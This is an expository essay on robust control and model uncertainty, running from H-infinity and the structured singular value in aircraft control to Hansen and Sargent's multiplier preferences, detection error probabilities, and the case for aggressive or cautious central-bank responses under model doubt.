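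A goal can therefore be unattainable because of what the designer doesn't know, and the designer may then have to change it. In their list of design steps, Doyle and colleagues say to design a controller that meets the specifications if possible, and otherwise to modify the specifications or try a more general type of controller.

### Goals written as fictitious uncertainty

The performance condition |Wp S| < 1 has the same form as the stability condition |WT| < 1. Doyle, Wall and Stein (1982) used this similarity in *Performance and robustness analysis for structured uncertainty*. Safonov and Fan summarize the paper's observation that "fictitious uncertainties" can represent performance specifications within a stability analysis.

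Suppose again that the feedback must at least halve errors. The designer can add to the loop an imaginary system that measures the remaining error, amplifies it by up to 2 with any phase, and feeds the result back in as a new disturbance. The real loop turns a disturbance into an error S times as large, so one trip around the combined loop multiplies the disturbance's size by up to 2|S|. By the small-gain argument, the combined loop is stable for every such imaginary system if and only if 2|S| is below 1, which is the original requirement. The designer can therefore use the same test for performance as for stability.

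Let D be the real, unknown modelling error and Dp the fictitious block, each with a gain of at most 1. The combined loop is at the edge of instability when

1 + W T D − Wp S Dp = 0

The designer doesn't know the phase of either block, so in the worst case the two terms have the same phase and add up to −(|WT| + |Wp S|). The loop is therefore stable for all D and Dp if and only if |Wp S| + |WT| is below 1. This is the robust performance test again, derived here as a stability test with two uncertain blocks.

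A large system may have a block for each actuator, each doubtful parameter and the performance requirement. The designer places these blocks along the diagonal of a matrix, with zeros elsewhere. At each frequency, she finds the smallest blocks that would bring the loop to the edge of instability, measuring their size by the largest gain among them. The structured singular value, μ, is one divided by that size. If μ is below 1 at every frequency, the loop meets its performance requirement on every plant in the set. In the example with a single loop, μ is |Wp S| + |WT|.

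The zeros off the diagonal improve on the ordinary singular values of 1978, which allow for errors that leak from any channel into any other. In Lehtomaki and colleagues' two-loop control system, the possibility of such a leak limited the guarantee to errors of about 7%. If the designer can rule out leaks and is unsure only about how strongly each command acts, the permitted error is much larger, and μ reflects that.

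Computing μ exactly is difficult, so engineers usually compute an upper bound by rescaling the signals that pass between the blocks and then taking an ordinary singular value. Safonov and Fan report that Doyle proved the best such bound is exact for up to three blocks, if each can have any phase. They also report that Doyle and Safonov showed that finding the best scaling is a convex problem, which a computer can solve reliably. By their account, Safonov had defined the reciprocal of μ in 1980, two years before Doyle introduced the name and the Greek letter, though Safonov has a personal interest in who gets credit for the idea.

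The fictitious block is relevant to the comparison between doubt about models and doubt about goals because, in the equation above, D and Dp differ only in their weights. The two also trade off at a fixed rate. With a loop gain of 4, ten more percentage points of plant error use up as much of the available margin as raising Wp from 2 to 2.4.

The goal is still definite despite this symmetry. D covers things that might be true of the aircraft, and an engineer could narrow it down by taking measurements. Dp is a device for expressing one definite standard, which the designer sets when she chooses Wp, and it doesn't correspond to anything in the aircraft or in the minds of its passengers. If she doubts whether errors should fall to a half or to a quarter, the calculation doesn't represent that doubt, though she could run it with both weights. At a 50% plant error, the sum is 0.8 for Wp = 2 and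 1.2 for Wp = 4, so the controller meets the looser standard but not the stricter one.

In this case the designer could also protect herself by designing for the stricter standard, since a controller that cuts errors to a quarter has also halved them. If she is unsure how demanding to be, she can therefore take the strictest standard as a fixed goal, provided it is attainable. Doubt about what should count is harder to handle. Doyle and colleagues give passenger comfort as an example of a control objective, expressed as a limit on an airliner's vertical acceleration. To include it, the designer has to list acceleration among the signals she wants to keep small and give it a weight. Otherwise μ can be well below 1 while the flight is still as rough as with the first autopilot, whose objective counted only altitude error.

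### How large a set?

The guarantee covers every plant in the set, including plants that could never exist. Kwakernaak thought this "conservativeness" seriously handicapped the basic test. If the real variation comes from a single parameter, a disk large enough to contain it may also contain plants of a completely different kind that make the test fail, even though they would never occur in practice.

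Suppose that the aircraft's response is between one and three times the modelled value and that its phase is exactly right. A disk centred on the model's value of 1 needs a radius of 2 to reach 3, so it also extends to −1, which describes an aircraft that descends on a nose-up command. No controller that holds altitude can work for both that aircraft and the modelled one, so every useful design fails the test. Yet the actual loop may be safe. If the nominal loop behaves like an integrator, for example, it is stable at any positive gain.

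The design can pass this test if the designer changes only her description of the uncertainty, leaving the aircraft and the controller as they are. She takes 2 as the nominal response and W as 0.5, so the disk runs from 1 to 3. For the integrator loop, |T| never exceeds 1, so |WT| never exceeds 0.5 and the design passes. The new disk still contains phase errors of up to 30 degrees that cannot occur, but here they don't make the design fail.

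Kwakernaak recommends letting the numerator and denominator of the transfer function vary separately. Errors in the denominator, such as a wrong damping coefficient, then lead to a condition on S instead of T. At a loop gain of 4, the loop tolerates an error of up to 125% in the whole of P (1/0.8), but up to 500% in the denominator alone (1/0.2). Separate treatment is most useful at low frequencies, where high feedback gain makes S small. He considers the basic test well suited to high frequencies, where unmodelled dynamics can fill the whole disk.

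Doyle and Stein defend the test on similar grounds. If the designer knows nothing about the error except its size, the test is not conservative, because whenever it fails, some plant in the set goes unstable. The test becomes conservative when a well-understood error is described as if only its size were known. Doyle and Stein mention designers who do this deliberately, either treating an accurately modelled nonlinearity as uncertain because their methods can't handle it, or leaving known dynamics out of the model to simplify it. In such cases W reflects the limits of the method more than the designer's ignorance of the plant.

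The structured singular value removes much of the remaining conservatism, and its inventors described it in 1982 as a nonconservative measure. That description holds for blocks that can take any phase. But a mass or a spring constant is a real number, and treating it as a block with unknown phase again adds plants that can't exist. *Structured Uncertainty in Control System Design* (Doyle, 1985) addresses the case in which the designer knows the parameters are real.

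Doyle and colleagues accept some conservatism to keep the theory simple. When the true set is too hard to handle mathematically, they enclose it in a larger, easier one. Designing for the larger set may rule out a controller that would have been better for the true set, and the designer may never find out. They still call the resulting theory "remarkably practical".

The opposite mistake, a set that is too small, is harder to see and can be more dangerous. The textbook describes how to estimate W from data. An engineer drives the plant with sine waves at several frequencies, measures the size and phase of the response, and repeats the experiment several times. She fits a nominal P to typical values, then chooses a W at least as large as every relative deviation she observed. The resulting set covers the experiments, but whether it covers the next flight depends on how well they sampled the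 conditions the aircraft will meet. A few more repetitions under the same conditions won't settle that. Ideally, the set would contain everything the real system can produce, but the textbook calls this obviously impossible and says that an engineer who relies on any model will always need a "leap of faith".

Hansen and Sargent, who work with probability distributions, measure the size of the set by relative entropy instead of a radius at each frequency, but somebody still has to choose its size. A designer can use H-infinity theory to calculate how much uncertainty a given controller will tolerate. In the example with a loop gain of 4, the controller tolerates 75% uncertainty if it must halve errors, but she can't work out from the theory whether her model of the aircraft is off by 50% or 80%.

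## How Hansen and Sargent represent a distrusted economic model

An engineer can test her plant repeatedly, but a central bank has only one economy's history to learn from, and random shocks obscure how that economy responds to policy. Many models fit this history about equally well. Hansen and Sargent therefore define the set of models statistically, as the alternatives that are hard to distinguish from the decision-maker's model using the available data.

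### Agents who never doubt their model

In the 1970s, macroeconomists borrowed control theory to describe how households and governments plan. Hansen and Sargent (2001) recall in *Acknowledging Misspecification in Macroeconomic Theory* that economists adopted the version that assumes the model is correct, just as engineers were finding that version fragile. It suited the hypothesis of rational expectations, under which the people in an economic model assign the same probabilities to events as the model does. Economists usually defended this hypothesis by arguing that people have a reason to correct any error they can readily detect.

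Economists doubt their models. They test them against rivals, filter out seasonal movements that they don't expect the model to explain, or claim to explain only a few selected facts. Under rational expectations, the households in the model have no such doubts, even though the approach was meant to put them on the same footing as the economist. Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003), in *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, trace the difference to data, because the standard defence of rational expectations in effect gives households an infinite history to learn from, while econometricians have a short one and remain unsure.

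Karl Brunner and Allan Meltzer had raised the problem for monetary policy in 1967, before the engineers' troubles with LQG. They wrote that a theorist could assume reliable knowledge of the economy's structure, but the policy-maker was "not as fortunate". They proposed a minimax strategy for choosing among indicators of monetary policy.

### A baseline and its neighbours

Hansen and Sargent's decision-maker has one fully specified model, which they call the approximating model. In the linear case it is

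x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + C ε(t+1)

Here x is the state of the economy, u is the policy instrument, such as an interest rate, and ε is a set of independent normal shocks with mean 0 and variance 1. Hansen and Sargent represent an error in the model by replacing ε with ε + w, where w can depend in any way on the current and past states. Suppose 90% of a deviation in output persists to the next period in the baseline model, but the true figure is 95%. If C equals 1, then w is 0.05x, a systematic pattern that the baseline treats as noise. w can also represent missing lags and nonlinearities.

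Relative entropy measures how far such an alternative lies from the baseline. If the baseline gives each outcome a probability p and the alternative gives it q, then

relative entropy = Σ q log(q/p)

The logarithm of q/p is the evidence that one outcome provides for the alternative over the baseline. Relative entropy is therefore the average evidence per observation if the alternative is true. It is zero when the two models agree, and about 0.11 when the baseline is a fair coin and the alternative lands tails 73% of the time. If w shifts the mean of one shock, relative entropy is w²/2, so small shifts produce very little evidence.

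This measure also rules out some errors. If an alternative gives a positive probability to an event that the baseline considers impossible, its relative entropy is infinite. A central bank can therefore doubt the probability its model gives to a banking crisis, but if the model rules out banking crises, all the alternatives do too. *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2004) explains that in the continuous-time version, the alternatives can change the direction in which the economy tends to drift but not its volatility.

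### The exponential formula

In multiplier preferences, an imagined opponent chooses the alternative probabilities q, and pays a price of θ per unit of relative entropy. For any given action, the opponent minimizes

Σ q u + θ Σ q log(q/p)

where u is the utility of each outcome. The decision-maker then picks the action for which this minimum is highest. The opponent is only a device for finding a decision that holds up under the alternatives.

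The minimum has a simple form. Suppose the opponent moves a little probability from one outcome to another. At the best choice of q, no such move can lower the total, which requires

u + θ log(q/p) = V

with the same constant V for every outcome. Solving for q gives q = p exp((V − u)/θ). The probabilities q must sum to 1, and this determines V:

V = −θ log E[exp(−u/θ)]

The expectation E uses the baseline probabilities p. The worst-case probabilities q are proportional to p exp(−u/θ), so they give more weight to outcomes with low utility than the baseline does. Under these worst-case probabilities, u + θ log(q/p) equals V for every outcome. The opponent's total is the average of this quantity under q, so its minimum is V.

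Suppose a gamble yields a utility of 0 or 1 at even odds, and θ is 1. The bad outcome gets a weight of exp(0) = 1 and the good one a weight of exp(−1) ≈ 0.37, so the probability of the bad outcome rises from 0.50 to 1/1.37 ≈ 0.73. Expected utility falls to 0.27. The opponent's penalty adds back 0.11, so the gamble's value is 0.38, compared with 0.50 for someone who trusts the baseline. At θ = 10, the penalty for distortion is high and the value is 0.49. At θ = 0.1, the bad outcome is almost certain under the distorted probabilities and the value is 0.07.

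Because V is a minimum, expected utility under any alternative model is at least V minus θ times that model's relative entropy. Reducing θ lowers V, but it also makes this lower bound fall more slowly as relative entropy increases.

These preferences are widely used. *Risk Sensitivity and Stationary Equilibrium in Incomplete Markets* (2026), for example, has households apply the exponential formula to their future income. It notes that the formula describes a household that distrusts its model of income just as well as one that trusts the model but is more averse to risk.

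### A price that is too low

In the coin example, the value can never fall below 0, however small θ is, because the worst outcome has a utility of 0. With a quadratic loss, utility has no lower bound. Suppose utility is minus the square of a forecast error, and in the baseline the error is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. If the opponent shifts the mean by w, the expected loss rises by w² and the penalty by θw²/2. When θ is below 2, the loss rises by more than the penalty, so the opponent can drive the value to minus infinity by making w arbitrarily large.

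The exponential formula gives the value when θ is above 2:

V = (θ/2) log(1 − 2/θ)

This value is −1.12 at θ = 10, −1.39 at θ = 4 and −3.2 at θ = 2.1, compared with −1 for someone who trusts the model. The opponent lowers it by raising the error's variance to 1.25, 2 and 21 respectively. The breakdown value of θ is 2, which plays the same role as the lower limit on γ² in the H-infinity game.

A better policy can lower the breakdown value. If a different forecasting rule halves the typical error, the variance falls to a quarter of its previous level and the breakdown value falls to 0.5. But below the lowest breakdown value that any available policy can achieve, every policy scores minus infinity, so the criterion can no longer rank them.

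Some problems do not break down for any positive θ. If utility equals the normally distributed outcome, the opponent's gain from shifting the mean by w is proportional to the size of w, while the penalty is θw²/2, so the opponent chooses w = −1/θ. The value is then the original mean minus 1/(2θ).

### Sets of probabilities and the axioms

The constraint version limits the opponent's relative entropy instead of penalizing it. The decision-maker maximizes the lowest expected utility over all alternatives whose relative entropy is at most η. With η at 0.11, the opponent in the coin example again raises the bad outcome's probability to 0.73, and the value is 0.27 because there is no penalty to add back. θ acts as the Lagrange multiplier on the constraint. Hansen and colleagues show that, for a given decision problem, a suitable θ leads to the same policy as a given η. They also note that some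 versions are easier to solve and others easier to interpret.

The constraint version is a special case of max-min expected utility, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived from axioms in 1989. They wanted to account for Ellsberg's observation that many people would rather bet on an urn they know to be half red and half black than on one with an unknown mixture, whichever colour they have to bet on. No single probability for red in the second urn explains this preference. But if that probability could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, either bet on the second urn has a worst-case chance of winning of 0.4, compared with 0.5 for the known urn. Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms imply that there is a set of probabilities but don't determine what is in it, whereas Hansen and Sargent build the set from a single baseline and a single number.

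A penalty on distorting the model and a fixed limit on distortion can rank the same options differently. Suppose the choice is between a sure utility of 0.6 and an even-odds gamble on 0 or 2. With a penalty of θ = 1, the gamble is worth 0.57, so the decision-maker takes the sure 0.6. Now suppose both options yield these utilities only if a fair coin, whose odds nobody doubts, lands heads, and yield 0 otherwise. Averaging over the coin halves the utilities, so the sure option is worth 0.3 and the gamble, now on 0 or 1, is worth 0.38. The decision-maker now prefers the gamble, because the opponent gains less from distorting the odds when the stakes are smaller and so distorts them less. With a fixed limit of 0.11 instead, the gamble is worth 0.54 without the coin and 0.27 with it, so the decision-maker prefers the sure option in both cases.

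Gilboa and Schmeidler's certainty independence axiom rules out such reversals. In 2006, Fabio Maccheroni, Massimo Marinacci and Aldo Rustichini weakened it so that the ranking must stay the same if the coin's consolation utility changes from 0 to another sure amount, but may change with the coin's odds. Preferences that satisfy the weaker axioms, which they called variational, rank options by the minimum, over probability distributions, of expected utility plus a convex penalty for distorting the probabilities. A penalty of zero inside a set of distributions and infinity outside it gives max-min expected utility, and a penalty of θ times relative entropy gives multiplier preferences.

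Tomasz Strzalecki showed in 2011 that adding Savage's sure-thing principle leaves multiples of relative entropy from a single baseline as the only possible penalties. The principle says that if two options give the same outcome in some event, that outcome should not affect the choice between them.

The axioms came years after the criterion, and they show what patterns of choice someone accepts by using it. Hansen and Sargent seem relaxed about them. In a textbook chapter, *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, they sympathize with Savage's remark that axioms "should be forgotten" once they have justified a formula.

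### The time-consistency dispute

Larry Epstein and his coauthors Zengjing Chen and Martin Schneider objected to the constraint version in 2000 and 2001. They argued that a decision-maker who set a single limit on total model error over the whole future could make a plan and later want to abandon it.

Suppose the coin gamble pays out next year and some unrelated news has a 1% chance of arriving this year. With a budget of 0.11, the gamble is worth 0.27, so the decision-maker plans to choose it over a sure 0.2, whether or not the news arrives. But the set includes a model in which the news is almost impossible and, if it does arrive, the bad outcome is certain. Making the news almost impossible uses only about 0.01 of the 0.11. Making the bad outcome certain after the news uses almost none, because relative entropy weights that change by the news's tiny probability in that model. If the news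 then arrives and the decision-maker goes back to the original set, the opponent can pick this model. The gamble becomes worthless, and she accepts the 0.2 she had planned to refuse.

In *Time Inconsistency of Robust Control?* (2001), Hansen and Sargent replied that multiplier preferences are time consistent by construction, since a constant penalty leaves no budget to reallocate. For the constraint version, they proposed tracking the unused budget. When the news arrives, the opponent may use only what the original plan had set aside for that event. In the example this amount is still 0.11, so the gamble stays at 0.27. They saw "very little appeal" in distorting the probabilities of events that had already happened.

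Hansen and Sargent conceded that their remedy requires some commitment, because the decision-maker has to stick to the remaining budget. That budget also depends on things that might have happened but didn't, which Epstein and Schneider found unattractive. Hansen and Sargent compared this dependence with models of habit, where a person's current tastes depend on past consumption, which depended on what she expected at the time.

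Chen and Epstein preferred a separate limit for each date and event. Hansen and Sargent asked why a decision-maker would commit to such limits, and doubted that a researcher could specify them sensibly. In the example where output persists at 95% instead of 90%, w is 0.05x, where x is output's deviation from normal, so the relative entropy of the error in each period grows with the square of x. It is sixteen times as large when output is four units from normal as when it is one unit away. A limit for each period would have to vary with the state to admit even this simple error, whereas an overall limit or a constant penalty lets the opponent choose how the error varies.

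The objection matters little when computing a policy. Under a standard condition, the policy is the same whether the two players commit to their plans at the outset or move period by period, and the usual methods of dynamic programming apply. The objection matters more if the criterion is supposed to describe a person's preferences, since it isn't obvious that people keep track of how much of their allowed pessimism remains.

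Hansen and Sargent (2020) returned to this issue in *Structured Ambiguity and Model Misspecification*. In *Navigating Uncertainty*, Hansen describes a tension between dynamic consistency and admissibility. A decision rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well under every model and better under some. He adds that some common approaches to ambiguity aversion are incompatible with using a statistical measure of distance to limit the set of models.

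### How much doubt the data allow

Hansen and Sargent choose θ by asking whether the worst-case model it produces would be hard to distinguish from the baseline. Suppose that either model is equally likely to have generated the data, and a statistician picks the one under which the data are more likely. The detection error probability is the probability that she picks wrongly. Okubo notes in *On the Computation of Detection Error Probabilities under Normality Assumptions* that this is the average of two error rates, one for each model. It is 50% when the models are identical and falls towards zero as they become more different.

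Suppose an outcome is normal with variance 1, and its mean is 0.2 under the baseline model and 0 under the worst-case model. With 100 independent observations, the statistician picks the baseline if the sample average is above 0.1, and the worst-case model otherwise. The average has a standard deviation of 0.1, so she picks the wrong model when the average is more than one standard deviation from the true mean, in the direction of the other model's mean. This happens about 16% of the time, whichever model is true.

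If utility is the outcome itself, the opponent shifts the mean down by 1/θ, so this worst-case model corresponds to θ = 5. A decision-maker who wants to guard against models with a detection error of at least 16% would therefore set θ to 5, which lowers the value of the outcome from 0.2 to 0.1. With 400 observations, the same two models would be confused only about 2% of the time. Restoring the 16% error requires a shift of 0.1, which raises θ to 10. Doubling every utility also doubles the θ that produces the same distortion. Because θ depends on both the sample size and the units of utility, a value from one study can't simply be carried over to another.

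In *Acknowledging Misspecification*, Hansen and Sargent apply the method to Laurence Ball's small open-economy model. With 147 observations and θ set to 25, the detection error probability is 25%. They conclude that a monetary authority could reasonably want to guard against errors of this size.

Anderson and colleagues derive an upper bound on the test's error probability that can be computed without simulation. For a constant shift w and N observations, the bound is ½ exp(−Nw²/8), which gives 30% in the example with 100 observations, so it can be loose. They also find that the distortion determining the bound adds directly to the compensation investors require for bearing risk. Standard models with plausible risk aversion predict too little compensation, so an economist can ask how much doubt about the model would make up the difference, and whether the available data would dispel that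 doubt.

A high detection error probability shows that the data could have come from the worst-case model, but not that the model is likely. Someone still has to decide whether 16% is high enough, and the test compares only two models. But the statistician's error rate is easier to judge than a value of θ alone, and it ties the size of the set of models to the length of the data record.

According to Anderson and colleagues, the decision-maker doesn't just learn the truth because the models in question take so long to tell apart that someone who discounts the future will accept the doubt as permanent. In an example where 100 quarterly observations give a detection error of 16%, reducing it to 2% takes another 75 years of data.

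Hansen and Sargent admit that "the family of candidate models is ad hoc" in all approaches to robustness. They are also unsure whether a budget chosen under one economic policy would be right under another, but point out that rational expectations has the same problem, since it amounts to a budget of zero. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026) raises the related concern that the set of models is centred on the baseline, however general the doubt. If the baseline has the wrong sign for some effect of policy, the set is centred on the wrong answer.

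### Several baselines, all of them doubtful

A policy-maker may have several reasonable models and trust none of them fully. In their later work, Hansen and Sargent separate three kinds of uncertainty she can face. Risk, in Knight's sense, means that she knows the probabilities. Ambiguity means that she doesn't know how much weight to give each model. Misspecification means that the models' own probabilities are wrong in unknown ways.

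Suppose the mean outcome is 0 under one model and 0.4 under another, with a variance of 1 under both, and the policy-maker starts with equal weights on the two. The variance is risk, and if it were her only concern, the value would be 0.2. In *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification* (2024), Hansen and Sargent use separate penalties for misspecification within each model and ambiguity about how to weight the models. The opponent first distorts each model. With a penalty of 5, this lowers the value under each model by 0.1, to −0.1 and 0.3. The opponent then distorts the weights. With a penalty of 0.4, the weight on the worse model rises to 0.73, and the overall value falls to about 0.05. Misspecification accounts for 0.10 of the loss and ambiguity for 0.05.

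Ambiguity alone can never lower the value below 0, the mean in the worse model, however small the penalty for distorting the weights. Misspecification can, because it lets in models that nobody has written down. Hansen and Sargent argue against treating misspecification as more ambiguity, which would mean listing all the neighbouring models and weighting them as well. They say there are too many, and that any set of weights over such a vast space of models gives zero probability to a large part of it.

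This separation changed how Hansen and Sargent read the axioms of Maccheroni and colleagues and of Strzalecki, which their 2001 formulation of robust control had motivated. They now propose treating the unknown state in those axioms as the identity of the correct model. Under that reading, the axioms describe doubt about the weights and leave out the doubt about the models themselves that had prompted the work. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2020) supplies axioms for a decision-maker who starts with a set of models and regards all of them as simplifications.

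The approach is still developing. *Misspecification-Averse Estimation* (2026) applies variational preferences to statistical estimation. In *Macroeconomic Uncertainty Prices when Beliefs are Tenuous* (2019, revised June 2026), Hansen and Sargent study an investor who doesn't know which of several models is best and suspects that all are wrong. In the 2024 paper, they also suggest that an analyst can vary the two penalty parameters instead of choosing a value for each. Seeing how the worst-case probabilities and the best policy change shows the analyst which doubts matter most for the decision.

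In all of these calculations, the opponent distorts probabilities and leaves the utility function alone. Hansen and Sargent's textbook chapter does let utility depend on the unknown parameter, but they describe this as arguably a shorthand for future consequences that the model leaves out. On this reading, apparent doubt about the objective is doubt about the model. For example, a household may be unsure how much it values savings because it doesn't know how long its members will live. A fuller model would include their lifespans and keep the utility function fixed.

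## What model doubt recommends to a central bank

When inflation drifts from its target, a central bank has to decide how far to move its interest rate. In the 1960s, economists concluded that doubt about the effect of policy called for caution. By about 2000, most economists using worst-case methods were finding that doubt called for larger moves. The two groups used different decision rules and often doubted different parts of the economy.

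### Acting on the forecast alone

The usual starting point is certainty equivalence, the shortcut that worked for the autopilot in random gusts. Herbert Simon published the result in 1956 and Henri Theil in 1957. Hansen and Sargent (2004) describe it as two steps in *“Certainty Equivalence” and “Model Uncertainty”*. The policymaker first works out the best plan as if she knew the future exactly, then replaces the unknown future values with her forecasts.

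Suppose inflation will be 2 points above target unless the bank acts, each unit of tightening lowers it by 1 point, and the loss is the square of the remaining gap. The bank tightens by 2 units, whether its forecasts usually miss by a tenth of a point or by three points.

### An unpredictable instrument

In 1967 William Brainard made the effect of policy itself uncertain. Barlevy (2010), in *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy*, gives a simple version:

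gap = x − (k + e) r + noise

Here x is the gap the bank would face if it did nothing, r is the amount of tightening and k is the average effect of one unit. The error e has mean 0 and standard deviation s. Apart from a constant for the noise, the expected loss is

(x − k r)² + s² r²

The first term shrinks as the bank approaches a full correction, but the second grows with every unit of tightening. The best choice is

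r = k x / (k² + s²)

If k is 1 and s is 0.5, the bank should make 80% of the full correction. For a 2-point gap, this means 1.6 units instead of 2, which reduces the expected loss from 1 to 0.8. The autopilot's best command fell for the same reason when the aircraft's response to it was random.

Under the same doubt, a central bank that guards against the worst case can tighten more than one that averages over the possibilities. Suppose one unit of tightening lowers inflation by either 0.5 or 1.5 points. If the two values are equally likely, they have the mean and standard deviation used above, so a bank that averages still tightens by 1.6 units. But if policy turns out to be weak, 1.6 units leave inflation 1.2 points too high. The full 2 units leave it either 1 point too high or 1 point too low, and no other choice has a smaller worst error, so a bank following the worst-case rule makes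 the full correction.

Doubting its model doesn't always lead a central bank to respond strongly. If the effect could be anything from −0.5 to 2.5 points, any tightening might raise inflation, and the worst-case rule is to do nothing. Barlevy argues that aggressive responses come from the particular models economists studied, and that a concern for robustness can lead to caution for much the same reasons as in Brainard's problem. Uhlig (2015), commenting on a paper by Hansen and Sargent, also describes some doubts that leave the decision unchanged and others that restore caution.

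### Inflation that might not fade

A bank may also be unsure how long inflation lasts. Suppose it knows that each unit of tightening lowers inflation next period by 1 point, but it dislikes large moves, so its loss is the squared gap between next period's inflation and the target, plus the squared tightening. Inflation is 2 points above target and, according to the bank's model, would stay there without tightening. The best response is 1 unit. Now suppose that, without tightening, each point above target today could become anything from 0.8 to 1.2 points next period. The worst case is 1.2, because it leaves the most inflation behind, and the best response to it is 1.2 units.

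Averaging over that range leaves the one-period answer at 1 unit, but over a longer horizon it can favour a stronger move. Suppose the bank acts once, bringing inflation to 2 − r, and inflation then carries over to a second period with a persistence that averages 1. If the bank counts the squared gap in both periods, the best tightening is 1.33 units when it knows the persistence is 1, and 1.38 when the persistence has a standard deviation of 0.5. Barlevy cites work by Gregory Chow, Roger Craine and Ulf Söderström in which uncertainty with known probabilities can call for a stronger response.

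Real central banks are uncertain about both the effect of their policy and the persistence of inflation, and the two doubts call for opposite responses. When the policy effect is uncertain, the bank should do less, because the outcome becomes more variable the more it uses its instrument. When persistence is uncertain, the bank should do more, because the outcome becomes more variable the more inflation it leaves in place.

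Hansen and Sargent's multiplier preferences, under which an imagined opponent distorts the model subject to a penalty, tend to produce the second kind of doubt. Their 2004 paper shows that a version of certainty equivalence still holds. The bank still plans first as if the future were known, and then forecasts with the distorted model, but the size of the shocks now affects its decision. Giordani and Söderlind (2004), in *Solution of macromodels with Hansen–Sargent robust policies*, explain that the opponent concentrates on the variables with the largest forecast errors, where noise makes a distortion hardest to detect. They find that robustness makes policy more aggressive in a standard New Keynesian model, in which households and firms look ahead, even if the bank can't commit to future policy.

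### How much more aggressive?

Onatski and Stock (2002), in *Robust Monetary Policy Under Model Uncertainty*, tested how general this result was. They used a small model of the US economy Glenn Rudebusch and Lars Svensson estimated from quarterly data. In the model, next quarter's inflation is a weighted sum of inflation in the last four quarters, with weights that add up to 1, plus 0.14 times the output gap (the percentage by which output exceeds its potential). The output gap is a weighted sum of its two previous values, minus 0.10 times the average real interest rate over the past year. Inflation therefore doesn't fade by itself, and policy acts on it slowly, through output.

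The bank follows a simple rule, setting the interest rate by multiplying average inflation over the past year by one number and the output gap by another. (All variables are measured from their targets.) John Taylor had proposed 1.5 and 0.5 in 1993. Onatski and Stock looked for the best pair under several descriptions of what could be wrong with the model:

| What the bank guards against | Response to inflation | Response to output gap |
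|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shocks, with no model doubt | 2.71 | 1.58 |
| Worst mix of shocks and model errors, quadratic loss (H-infinity) | 6.42 | 2.75 |
| Worst mix of shocks and model errors, loss set by the largest deviation | 4.80 | 3.33 |
| Model errors that change over time, in every coefficient | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Model errors that change over time, only in the effects of interest rates on output and of output on inflation | 3.0 | 1.73 |

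If inflation is 1 point above target and output is at potential, the rule with no model doubt raises the interest rate by 2.7 points and the H-infinity rule raises it by 6.4. All four robust rules in the table respond more strongly to both inflation and the output gap. But when Onatski and Stock assumed that the errors were constant over time, the response to the output gap stayed about the same and the response to inflation became weaker than with no model doubt.

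Onatski and Stock attribute the strong responses to a case that a central bank would particularly fear, in which the economy is unstable without intervention and policy has almost no effect on it. A forceful rule limits the damage in that case, but it makes the economy volatile if the original model is roughly right. Noisy data barely changed the H-infinity rule. When they added moderate errors to both inflation and the output gap, the rule's response to inflation stayed between 5.8 and 6.2. Athanasios Orphanides, by contrast, had argued that measurement error should make policy gentler.

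The largest numbers in the table are the least informative about model doubt. According to Onatski and Stock, bad shocks alone could produce the worst cases behind them, even if the model had no errors. They prefer to let every coefficient drift over time, which gives a response to inflation of 3.2, only modestly above 2.71. They could not compute the rule with the smallest worst-case loss for such errors, so they looked for the rule that keeps the economy stable under the largest errors. Even this rule keeps it stable only for errors up to about 0.8 of a standard error when every coefficient can drift.

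### Three rival models

All of Onatski and Stock's alternatives lie close to one model. In *Robust Monetary Policy with Competing Reference Models*, Levin and Williams (2003) compared three models to see what happens if the bank starts from the wrong one. In a New Keynesian model, inflation and output depend on expectations and have no inertia of their own. In Rudebusch and Svensson's model, they depend only on the past. A model by Jeffrey Fuhrer lies between these two, with forward-looking households whose habits make spending slow to change.

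Levin and Williams gave the bank a loss of

variance of inflation + λ × variance of output gap + φ × variance of interest-rate changes

They let the interest rate respond to inflation, the output gap and its own previous value. The table shows how far the loss exceeds the best attainable in each model when λ is 1 and φ is 0.5:

| Rule chosen for | New Keynesian model | Fuhrer's model | Rudebusch and Svensson's model |
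|---|---|---|---|
| New Keynesian model | 4% | 48% | unstable |
| Fuhrer's model | 24% | 10% | 581% |
| Rudebusch and Svensson's model | 50% | 32% | 1% |
| Lowest average loss over all three | 26% | 15% | 12% |
| Lowest worst-case loss over all three | 27% | 10% | 89% |

For scale, they estimate that the loss in the United States was about 125% higher in the 1970s than in the 1990s. They would accept a rule that raises the loss by 25% or even 50%, but not by much more than 100%.

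The New Keynesian rule follows each interest rate increase with a larger one. This works if people expect the later increases and cut their spending now. In Rudebusch and Svensson's model nobody looks ahead, so the same rule destabilizes the economy. Marc Giannoni had made the New Keynesian rule robust to errors in its estimated coefficients, which made it depend more on past interest rates. Levin and Williams found that such rules performed poorly in Fuhrer's model and were unstable in Rudebusch and Svensson's, so protecting against small errors in one model had left the bank more exposed if another model was true.

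Averaging does much better here than worst-case choice. The economy in Fuhrer's model is volatile under any policy, with a loss of at least 19.5, so that model dominates the worst-case calculation. Compared with averaging, the worst-case rule lowers the loss in Fuhrer's model from 22.5 to 21.5 but raises it in Rudebusch and Svensson's from 12.7 to 21.5.

A good compromise also depends on what the bank wants. If it cares about inflation and smooth interest rates but not about output (λ = 0, with φ still at 0.5), the averaging rule raises the loss by 127%, 61% and 38% in the three models. In the two forward-looking models, the bank can control inflation through expectations and has almost no reason to respond to output. In Rudebusch and Svensson's model, it can control inflation only through output, so it needs to respond strongly to output. When the bank also cares about output itself, some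 response is best in all three models, and the best responses differ less. Levin and Williams also tested the averaging rules in five other models, where the extra loss was between 5% and 52% with λ at 1, and between 56% and 190% with λ at 0.

### Sims's objection

In *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty* (2001), the Princeton economist Christopher Sims accepted that worst-case choice might describe how people behave, but saw no reason to recommend it to a central bank. It can lead someone to accept a series of bets that together lose money for certain. Suppose a bettor holds two tickets on a draw from an urn of red and black balls. One pays 1 if the ball is red, the other pays 1 if it is black, and she thinks the chance of red is between 0.4 and 0.6. Each ticket alone is worth 0.4 in the worst case. If she considers each offer separately, she will sell each ticket for 0.41,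 giving up a certain 1 for 0.82.

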